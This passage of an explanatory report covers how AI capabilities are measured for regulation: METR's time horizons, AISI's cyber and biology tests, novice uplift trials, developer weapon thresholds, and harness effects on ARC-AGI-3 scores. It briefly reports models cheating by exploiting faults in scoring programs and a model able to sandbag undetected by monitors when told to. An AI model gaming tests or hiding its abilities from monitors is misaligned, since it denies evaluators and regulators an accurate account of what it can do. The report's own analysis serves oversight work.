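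Using one slope for all models should reduce this problem, and it predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation better than the other alternatives METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian improved on it by also allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. They found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Advancing from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

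Comparisons over time are more reliable, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The measured doubling time still depends somewhat on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 109 days since 2024 with the original set and 89 days with the enlarged one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR changed the tasks and the testing software.

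### The ceiling in 2026

The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. Only five of the 228 tasks in the full set would take a person 16 hours or more, and none would take longer than about 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, this was still the last update in the results page's log in early October.

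Cheating makes the problem worse. A model sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, for example by exploiting a fault in it. METR's staff look for such attempts and correct the scores, but they have to decide how to count them. The horizon is lower if they count a cheated attempt as a failure than if they count it as a success. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating.

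The highest of these is about 25 times the lowest. The upper two are longer than any task in the set, so they are extrapolated from the curve, and no result on long tasks supports them. A regulator would have to decide before the test how to score cheated attempts. A cheated attempt is a failure for a customer who wants working software, but it may be evidence of hacking skill for a regulator worried about hacking.

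METR plans to build longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. If a task takes a working month, or 167 hours, three successful attempts would need about 500 hours of skilled labour. Five such tasks would take as much human time as all the attempts in the original study, and any failed attempts would add to that.

### Four grades of cyber task

Working time is a poor guide to expertise when a task is short but difficult. An experienced analyst may notice in a minute a flaw that a beginner would never find. AISI addresses this by grading tasks according to who could do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes four kinds of person.

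| Grade | Who could do the task |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity, such as a data analyst |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years of professional experience, or a less skilled hacker for hire |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years of experience, or a specialist in one area, such as a developer of ransomware |
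| Expert | Someone with at least ten years of experience and deep knowledge of both attack and defence |

The grade depends on how much skill and experience a person would need to complete the task. This is a judgement about the task, so it resembles a demand level more than a human baseline. Two assessors might disagree about whether a problem needs two years of experience or four, and they could settle this only by giving the problem to people with each level of experience. AISI's own descriptions vary, and a summary of milestones in the same report equates the apprentice grade with less than a year's experience.

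In late 2023, the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-grade tasks. By 2025 they completed 50% on average. Performance also rose at the other grades, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-grade task.

These two milestones represent very different success rates. A model that made ten attempts at each of 20 expert tasks and succeeded once would have completed an expert-grade task, but its success rate would be 0.5%. If a model's ability level is the grade at which it succeeds half the time, the best models of 2025 were at the apprentice grade, much lower than a reader would infer from a headline about the first expert task.

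The rate may understate what the models could do. AISI says it doesn't always build a special harness or allow the maximum computing time, and a better harness alone raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points.

AISI also uses METR's method on its cyber tasks. In early 2023, models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person under ten minutes. By mid-2025 that length had risen to more than an hour, doubling roughly every eight months. These times are experts' estimates, not measurements. A regulator could report each task's grade and length together.

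Single tasks also don't measure the difficulty of completing many steps in a row. To measure this, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are networks of computers set up as practice targets. AISI reported results for the first three stages of one nine-stage range, testing each stage separately. By 2025, models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the three but seldom completed the other two.

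A later simulated network requires 32 steps. By the arithmetic in the bookkeeping example, a model with a 2% risk of an unrepaired mistake at each step would finish the sequence 52% of the time, and one with a 10% risk only 3%. In 2026, a model completed all 32 steps for the first time, though only in some attempts. Completing the sequence is better evidence of practical skill than solving separate puzzles, but it doesn't show how the model would fare against a company whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

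### Comparisons with PhD-level scientists

In chemistry and biology, AISI compares models directly with people. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, covering experimental design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent professional experience answered the questions and averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored up to 60% higher than they did.

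On the virology test, the best model's 60% lead is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so the model scored about 61% and still lost roughly four marks in ten. On AISI's biology questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%. Both comparisons need the actual scores beside them.

AISI made the questions difficult on purpose, which partly explains the low human scores. Low scores make it easier for a model to outscore the experts, but they may also mean that some experts were answering questions outside their speciality. The virology test described earlier avoided this problem by matching questions to each expert's speciality.

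Models also passed the experts on questions that include photographs of laboratory equipment or samples, though not until mid-2025. They can write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, in seconds, while an expert needs several hours. AISI has other language models grade the protocols out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory.

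The result was different for designing a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that biologists use to introduce genes into cells. Models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases, even from general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. The report describes models as having knowledge "well beyond PhD-level expertise", yet a PhD biologist who joined the pieces in the wrong order would have to start again. AISI has studied separately whether such knowledge helps novices in the laboratory.

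### From an expert's task to an expert

A model that completes most of a set of tasks that take an expert a day may still be unable to replace the expert for a day, because the tasks differ from the expert's job in ways that mostly favour the model.

METR's tasks have clear instructions, like GDPval's, and also produce results that a program can check. In ordinary work, people may not know for months whether someone did a job well. METR reports that models do substantially worse when they are graded on the overall quality of their work and not just on whether it passes an automatic test.

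Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how "messy" tasks are by counting how many of 16 features each one has, such as a changing environment, limited resources or irreversible mistakes. Their longer tasks averaged 3.2 of these features and never had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, compared with other tasks of the same length. If that pattern continued beyond the range they tested, the models' success rate on even a nine-feature paper would be 47 points lower than on a typical METR task of the same length.

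This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose features they expected models to struggle with. Models also improved just as quickly on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks under an hour, success in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Messiness is a reason to expect models to perform worse on real work, but it isn't evidence that progress there has stopped.

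The time a person needs for a work task depends heavily on how well they already know the project. METR gave a few real problems from one of its software projects to the people who maintained it and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81 minutes. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

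An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a capable newcomer than by an established employee. At METR's ratios, it would correspond to between 27 and 96 minutes of a maintainer's time. The comparison used only a handful of problems from one project, so the ratios could be very different in other workplaces. Even so, employers usually wouldn't consider someone an expert on a system if that person needed a whole morning to understand it.

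Reliability matters because somebody has to check the work and repair it when it fails. In METR's trial, maintainers took about three and a half minutes on average to assess a solution. Suppose a model succeeds half the time and a failed attempt is useless. If the maintainer could fix a problem in five minutes, using the model takes six minutes on average, which is three and a half to check the work plus half of the five-minute repair. For a 20-minute problem, using the model takes 13 and a half minutes on average and so saves time. If checking took as long as doing the work, a model with a 50% success rate would never save time. METR notes that some tasks would need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, which on the original Opus 4.5 curve limits the model to jobs of about 22 seconds.

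The most fundamental problem is that a task's difficulty for a model doesn't always follow the time it takes a person. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that people find easy and AI may not. AI can also quickly do some things that would take a person extremely long. One task in METR's trial was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, but three models failed in all 30 attempts.

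METR found that horizons for tasks done through a computer's screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on a job that required clicking through a company's accounts package. Saying only that the model "has a five-hour horizon" would badly mislead an employer who wanted it for the accounts job.

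In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, was unrelated to whether models could do it.

When a model's success rate depends only weakly on task length, its horizon is almost arbitrary. Suppose a model succeeds on 55% of one-minute tasks and 45% of eight-hour tasks. The fitted curve is nearly flat and crosses 50% at 22 minutes. If the model improved by two percentage points at both lengths, the crossing point would move to 76 minutes, more than tripling its horizon.

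Before adopting the measure, a regulator can check whether human time tracks difficulty for AI by plotting one against the other for each task, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend. They found a strong overall relationship for METR's software tasks. If the plot for another field showed no clear relationship, the regulator would do better to report success rates on named kinds of work. Where the relationship holds, the regulator still needs to state the conditions with the result, as in "80% success on well-specified software tasks that take a newcomer to the project 49 minutes".

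## Thresholds set by whom the model helps: novices or experts

In their rules for the most dangerous capabilities, developers and lawmakers usually use "novice" and "expert" to describe the person using the model, or the help that person receives. Earlier sections used the words to describe a model or a task. A model crosses the lower threshold when it lets beginners do something that used to take training, and the higher one when it lets trained people do something that only a few specialists, or nobody, could do before. Both thresholds concern uplift, so testing the model alone can't show whether it has crossed them.

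### What the rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they could not have got otherwise) in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can do all the engineering work on a threat without human help.

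Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar division, and the company's safety assessments label the two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. According to the policy's footnotes, the CB-2 user is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the specialists it would otherwise have to recruit number perhaps in the hundreds, and the harm is at least comparable to that of Covid-19.

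California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses "expert" to describe the help a model gives, not the user. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law doesn't define "expert-level" or prescribe a test for it, but it requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and the company deals with definitions like California's in separate documents, so a decision about CB-1 doesn't settle what SB 53 requires.

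Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the term "non-experts" for a model's users. Its definition of a dual-use model included one that could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is now of interest only as an early official statement of the uplift idea.

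The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For this risk, it refers to lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or increasing the impact they could achieve, rather than to novices or experts. Lowering barriers fits novices best, and increasing impact fits people who are already skilled. The Code leaves it to providers to define measurable tiers of risk.

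| Rule | Who receives the help | What the model has to provide | Comparison named in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody | A dangerous new threat, or the full engineering work without people | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | None |
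| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | A substitute for a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone | "Expert-level assistance" | Similar information available to the public from sources other than AI models |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Non-experts | A substantially lower barrier to entry | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact | None |

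These wordings require different evidence. A developer could argue whether a model gives "expert-level assistance" using a test of its answers, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 outscored most of the virologists. That result doesn't show that the model would help non-experts, or that a team could do without its specialist. A model could therefore fit California's wording without meeting either of Anthropic's thresholds.

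A model's measured effect depends as much on what it is compared with as on who uses it. Suppose that 4 of 100 novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 10 with everything available today, including free AI models, and 12 with a new model. The new model triples the success rate compared with 2021 and raises it by a fifth compared with today. If each new model only had to be compared with the last, ten releases that each raised the success rate by a fifth would together multiply it about sixfold, and no single release would look alarming. Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date prevents this. Those conditions are hard to reproduce in a test, however, because testers can block AI tools but can't easily restore the web to what it was in 2021.

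### How an uplift trial works

The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit novices or experts and randomly assign some to use the model and the rest to a comparison group with only ordinary internet access. The difference between the groups' results measures what the model adds to a search engine. If participants chose their own group, the keenest or most technically confident might choose the model, and researchers could mistake their talent for the model's help.

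The researchers also have to choose the endpoint, the result that counts as success, before they see the data. If they measured five unrelated outcomes and a useless model had a 5% chance of appearing to help on each, it would have a 23% chance of appearing to help on at least one, and an honest team could report an uplift that doesn't exist.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other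 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

The trial tested the models with the developers' safety filters switched off, so it measured what the models could do without these safeguards. All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but no authority over the design.

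The researchers had chosen completion of the three core tasks as their endpoint in advance. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, so the models made no detectable difference on this measure.

Other results were more favourable to the models. On the cell culture task, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference met that standard. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created. People with models also got further through the work, with a higher share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

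Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so the result is better treated as an estimate to check in the next trial than as a finding.

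### What 153 people can show

A difference of one person, between four successes and five, can't establish that models are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. A trial of about 150 people would have detected that difference nine times out of ten. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The table gives the chance of detecting a gain under the plan and, from power calculations Hong and colleagues made afterwards, at the observed success rate.

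| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | Chance that the trial detects the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (planned) | 40% | 90% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 17%, or three times the odds | 73% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12%, or twice the odds | 36% |

If a model had nearly doubled the number of novices who succeed, the study would have missed the effect about two times in three. With five successes in the internet group, at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the difference to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, the study would have needed roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

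The trial is more informative about very large effects. If models had turned most of these novices into competent laboratory workers, the result would have been obvious with far fewer participants. Hong and colleagues conclude that the average gain on a single task was probably modest and that a gain above 2.6 times is unlikely. That conclusion covers mid-2025 models and people who were still learning how to use them, and they warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

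Some results suggest that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong in a laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the cell culture task, the heaviest users of AI did not do detectably better than the others. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without models became more convinced that it would have helped.

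The trial also left out parts of the real problem. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine their separate tasks into one project. These simplifications make success easier in both groups, and the trial can't show whether a model would help more or less with the missing parts.

### Writing instructions and following them

AISI has reported a much larger effect. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

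An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success were 4.7 times those of the internet group. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so if 20 of 100 people succeed, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* wrongly described the ratio as people being almost five times as likely to succeed. How much the success rate rose depends on how well the internet group did.

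| Internet group's success rate | Success rate at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The two studies' results differ widely even when expressed in the same units. The odds ratio is about 0.8 for the main endpoint in Hong and colleagues' trial and about 1.8 for the cell culture task.

The endpoints explain much of this. A language model can write most of a protocol, so a novice who asks a sensible question and copies the answer might earn a good mark without understanding it. The result therefore partly measures the model's own ability. In Hong and colleagues' trial, an answer counted only after someone had carried it out by hand and produced a sample that passed a test. Participants had to notice when something looked wrong, avoid contamination and recover from mistakes over several weeks.

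Both findings can therefore be true. Novices need feasible instructions to succeed, but a lack of them may not be what stops most novices. If 80% of people with a model and 46% of those without had feasible instructions (an odds ratio of 4.7), but only one in ten of those with such instructions in either group could carry them out, the success rates would be 8% and 4.6%. A trial with 76 people in each group would usually miss that difference.

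AISI also says that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence of uplift than the protocol study. Five people in Hong and colleagues' trial succeeded without any model, so success with a model doesn't show that the model was necessary. Heavier users may also be more persistent. To separate persistence from the model's help, AISI would have to compare people randomly assigned to more or less use.

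For a threshold about creating a weapon, testing what people can do in a laboratory measures the danger more directly than testing what they can write. But written tests are cheaper and quicker, and they can reveal an improvement in the model before it shows up in laboratory results. A regulator could use them to decide when a laboratory trial is worth running, as long as the regulator doesn't report better written results as greater practical ability.

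### Why experts are harder to test

In the earlier bookkeeping example, a model helped beginners but made no difference to accountants. Experts usually have less room to improve, and small gains take large trials to detect. Suppose a model raised the experts' success rate from 80% to 85%. By the same calculation as before, a trial would need about 710 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A field with a few hundred leading specialists would not have enough of them for that trial, even if they all agreed to take part.

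Success or failure may also be the wrong thing to record. An expert who could already do the work may, with the model's help, do it in a week instead of two months. This would matter a great deal to a weapons programme, but the success rate would be 100% either way.

The higher thresholds involve work that nobody has done before, so researchers have no known answer to mark results against. They also can't ask participants to develop a new biological threat. They have to choose a harmless problem of similar difficulty and rely on expert opinion to judge whether it is similar. The work could also take a team months or years, whereas the novices had eight weeks.

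Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on whether the model can replace a specialist, so a trial would compare teams working with the model to teams working with a human specialist. The model would meet the threshold if the first group did about as well as the second. A third group would need to work with neither, to rule out the possibility that any good team could solve the problem. Each team counts as a single observation, so ten teams of five in each group would require 150 people with recent PhDs and still be a very small sample for showing that two methods work equally well.

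Hong and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't help novices much may still help experts, because an expert can ask precise questions and discard wrong answers, while a novice may not recognise them as wrong. They offer this as one reason why their results differ from reports of AI systems working well with trained researchers. A model that makes up one answer in five, for example, could badly mislead a novice but still save an expert a lot of time.

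### How developers decide without a trial

In practice, developers rely on benchmarks, expert opinion and argument. Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong case that their models are safe and that third parties judge whether that case is adequate.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, given recent test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections.

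A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The cybersecurity thresholds aren't defined in terms of novices or experts. The model does the expert's work itself, so no trial with human participants is necessary. OpenAI based its judgement on automated public and private benchmarks and on assessments by experts.

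The threshold still leaves room for interpretation. "Many" systems could mean five or five hundred. OpenAI's summary, repeated in its *Safety overview* (2026), describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step". That is a lower standard than working without human intervention, because a person could still guide some steps. Either reading might be a sensible basis for safeguards, but a court would want to know which one applied.

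OpenAI also made the decision alone. Under its framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI was rewriting this framework while it was judging Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced the revision on 18 August because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in the framework, which dates mostly from 2023.

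Anthropic has had to make similar judgements. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's thresholds, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and that it could save even experts substantial time. These time savings bring the model closer to CB-2, but a model can save specialists time without making them unnecessary.

The wording of CB-2 has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, describes the earlier version as focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading expertise. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called this a clarification, but a model that made expert-backed teams much faster without replacing anyone could arguably have met the old wording and would not meet the new one. A regulator that adopted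 a company's threshold would have to specify which version applies, or the company could change the law's effect by editing its policy.

Showing that a model is below a threshold is harder still. In February 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below a threshold for automating AI research, but its log of policy changes says the decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is one of the precautions for a model close to the threshold.

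Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, adds to the difficulty. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected by its monitors when testers instructed it to. There was no sign that Astra did so without being told to, and in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. To account for sandbagging, OpenAI's framework allows testers to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

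### Acting before the evidence is in

Precautionary classification means treating a model as having crossed a threshold because nobody can show that it hasn't. OpenAI initially handled Astra this way in August, and several developers did the same for biological weapons in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* concedes that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone might make a weapon, but argues that the stakes justify acting early.

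The power calculations support this argument. If a regulator required a statistically significant result before imposing safeguards, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would miss about two thirds of the models that doubled a novice's odds of success. Trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, when the models it tested were no longer the most capable. A developer that waited for proof would release several models before it had results for the first. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is also harder to undo than adding an unnecessary filter, because the developer can't recall a weapon or published weights.

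The same trial also provides some of the best evidence on the other side. Before it began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They overestimated the novices and, as far as one can tell from the trial, overestimated the models' help by much more. The expectations in the researchers' own plan were even further off. Precautionary decisions depend on this sort of expert judgement, so a regulator should expect some of those decisions to be wrong.

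A standard of "cannot rule out" is also very easy to meet. As models improve, no developer will be able to rule out much, and a label that applies to every leading model won't help a regulator distinguish between them. The standard also burdens people with legitimate purposes, such as vaccine researchers whose questions resemble dangerous ones and security staff who need to find flaws before attackers do. A company could even like announcing that its model might be dangerously capable, because the claim makes the model look impressive.

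Competition weakens the case for the most drastic precautions in particular. OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies will set the pace. The argument suits a company that would rather not pause, but it has force where no government can hold competitors to the same rule. It doesn't apply to a filter on a narrow set of weapons questions, which a company can run whatever its rivals do.

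The amount of evidence a regulator needs should depend on what the classification triggers. Reasonable doubt seems enough to justify monitoring, secure storage of the weights and narrow filters, all of which a developer can relax later. A long halt or a ban on release needs stronger evidence that the model gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. Either way, the regulator should state whether the decision rests on a demonstrated capability or on a failure to rule one out, and what result would reverse it. Otherwise a precaution could enter the public record as proof that the model helps novices.

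## How a regulator could run the test

Suppose a law places extra duties on the provider of any model that can complete at least 70% of a set of professional software tasks. A provider reports 64% for its new model, and the regulator decides to check. The regulator's choices, such as which version of the model to test and which tasks to throw out, can easily move the score by more than six points, so it should make most of them before it sees a result.

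### Who may test

In the EU, the job would fall to the Commission's AI Office, which has had the power to evaluate models since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office can check whether a provider is meeting its obligations if the information it has already collected is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel, but only in models with systemic risk. A test to decide whether a model belongs in that class would therefore probably have to rest on the first ground, for example as a check on whether the provider should have notified the Commission.

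The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. They took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a web page where the non-profit Future of Life Institute republishes the Act. The Commission can ask for anything from ordinary access through a programming interface to the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have and make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

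The Commission may also appoint outside experts. It has to consider whether they share owners or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test these models learned by working with developers, so there may be few suitable experts. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applicants.

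The US federal framework for testing the most advanced models is voluntary. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised it in August but not published it. Illinois will require audits from 2028. How much they add will depend on whether auditors repeat a developer's tests or only check its records.

When a regulator can't test a model itself, it depends on the developer's reports. The developer chooses the prompts, the harness and often the benchmarks, and outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model. Settings alone may explain the ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results for the same model on GPQA Diamond. But developers know best how to get good results from their models. The regulator should therefore ask for the provider's full set-up along with its 64%, and repeat that test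 before changing any part of the set-up.

### What the result is meant to show

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment, gives guidance on this kind of test. Its first two practices are to define the objective and to choose benchmarks that fit it, according to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft from Princeton University. A benchmark suits the 70% rule in the example, but a rule about how much a model helps novices needs a trial with people. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a separate draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until 22 February.

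The regulator also has to name the exact version of the model and say whether its safety filters are on. If a model can do 80% of the tasks but its filters block one task in eight at random, it will score 70%. That is the right figure for a rule about what the public can get from the product. The regulator should switch the filters off if the rule is about the model's capability, because users may find ways around them and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

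The AI Act's duties apply to providers of models, but people use models as part of larger systems. Burden and colleagues argue that testers may have to judge a model's generality together with components such as its tools, because the Act's definition refers to the many systems a model can be built into. They don't specify how much of the system a regulator should include. If the law doesn't specify this either, the result can depend on which components the tester chooses.

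### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human baseline.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports the results for private games at six levels of reasoning effort. The level controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

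| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
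| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two setups differ in what they retain from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning, and it condenses the record when a game gets long.

OpenAI had complained about this two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI said that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, use the changed settings.

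For a rule about what a model can do, a regulator should use Astra's 99.9% result. The adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts, much as a human player does, without supplying answers or outside tools, and it reflects how customers use the product. The 62.7% result, measured without that memory, matters to researchers but would understate what the product on sale can do.

Comparing two models, by contrast, requires testing both under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The EU's test for high-impact capabilities is also a comparison between models, so the Standard score is the better starting point. Even a shared harness can favour one model, because a model trained to rely on its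 earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes it. The regulator should therefore run the reference model on both harnesses too, and check whether the ranking changes.

A reasonable objection to the higher score is that ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so an outside tester has to trust that it contains nothing else. The Commission could use its access powers to inspect that reasoning. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs, and treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. A regulator that uses people as its standard should make the same distinction.

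The regulator also needs to set the computing budget. Under the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the level of reasoning effort, and it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. More effort did not always cost more, because the model sometimes needed fewer attempts or wasted less time on each. A spending limit of $20,000 would have stopped all six Standard runs before they finished, but let four of the six adapter runs finish. The safest course is to test several levels of effort and set any spending limit well above the cost of the best run.

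ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels each one. A regulator should do the same, but the law must still specify which score counts.

### Faulty and leaked tasks

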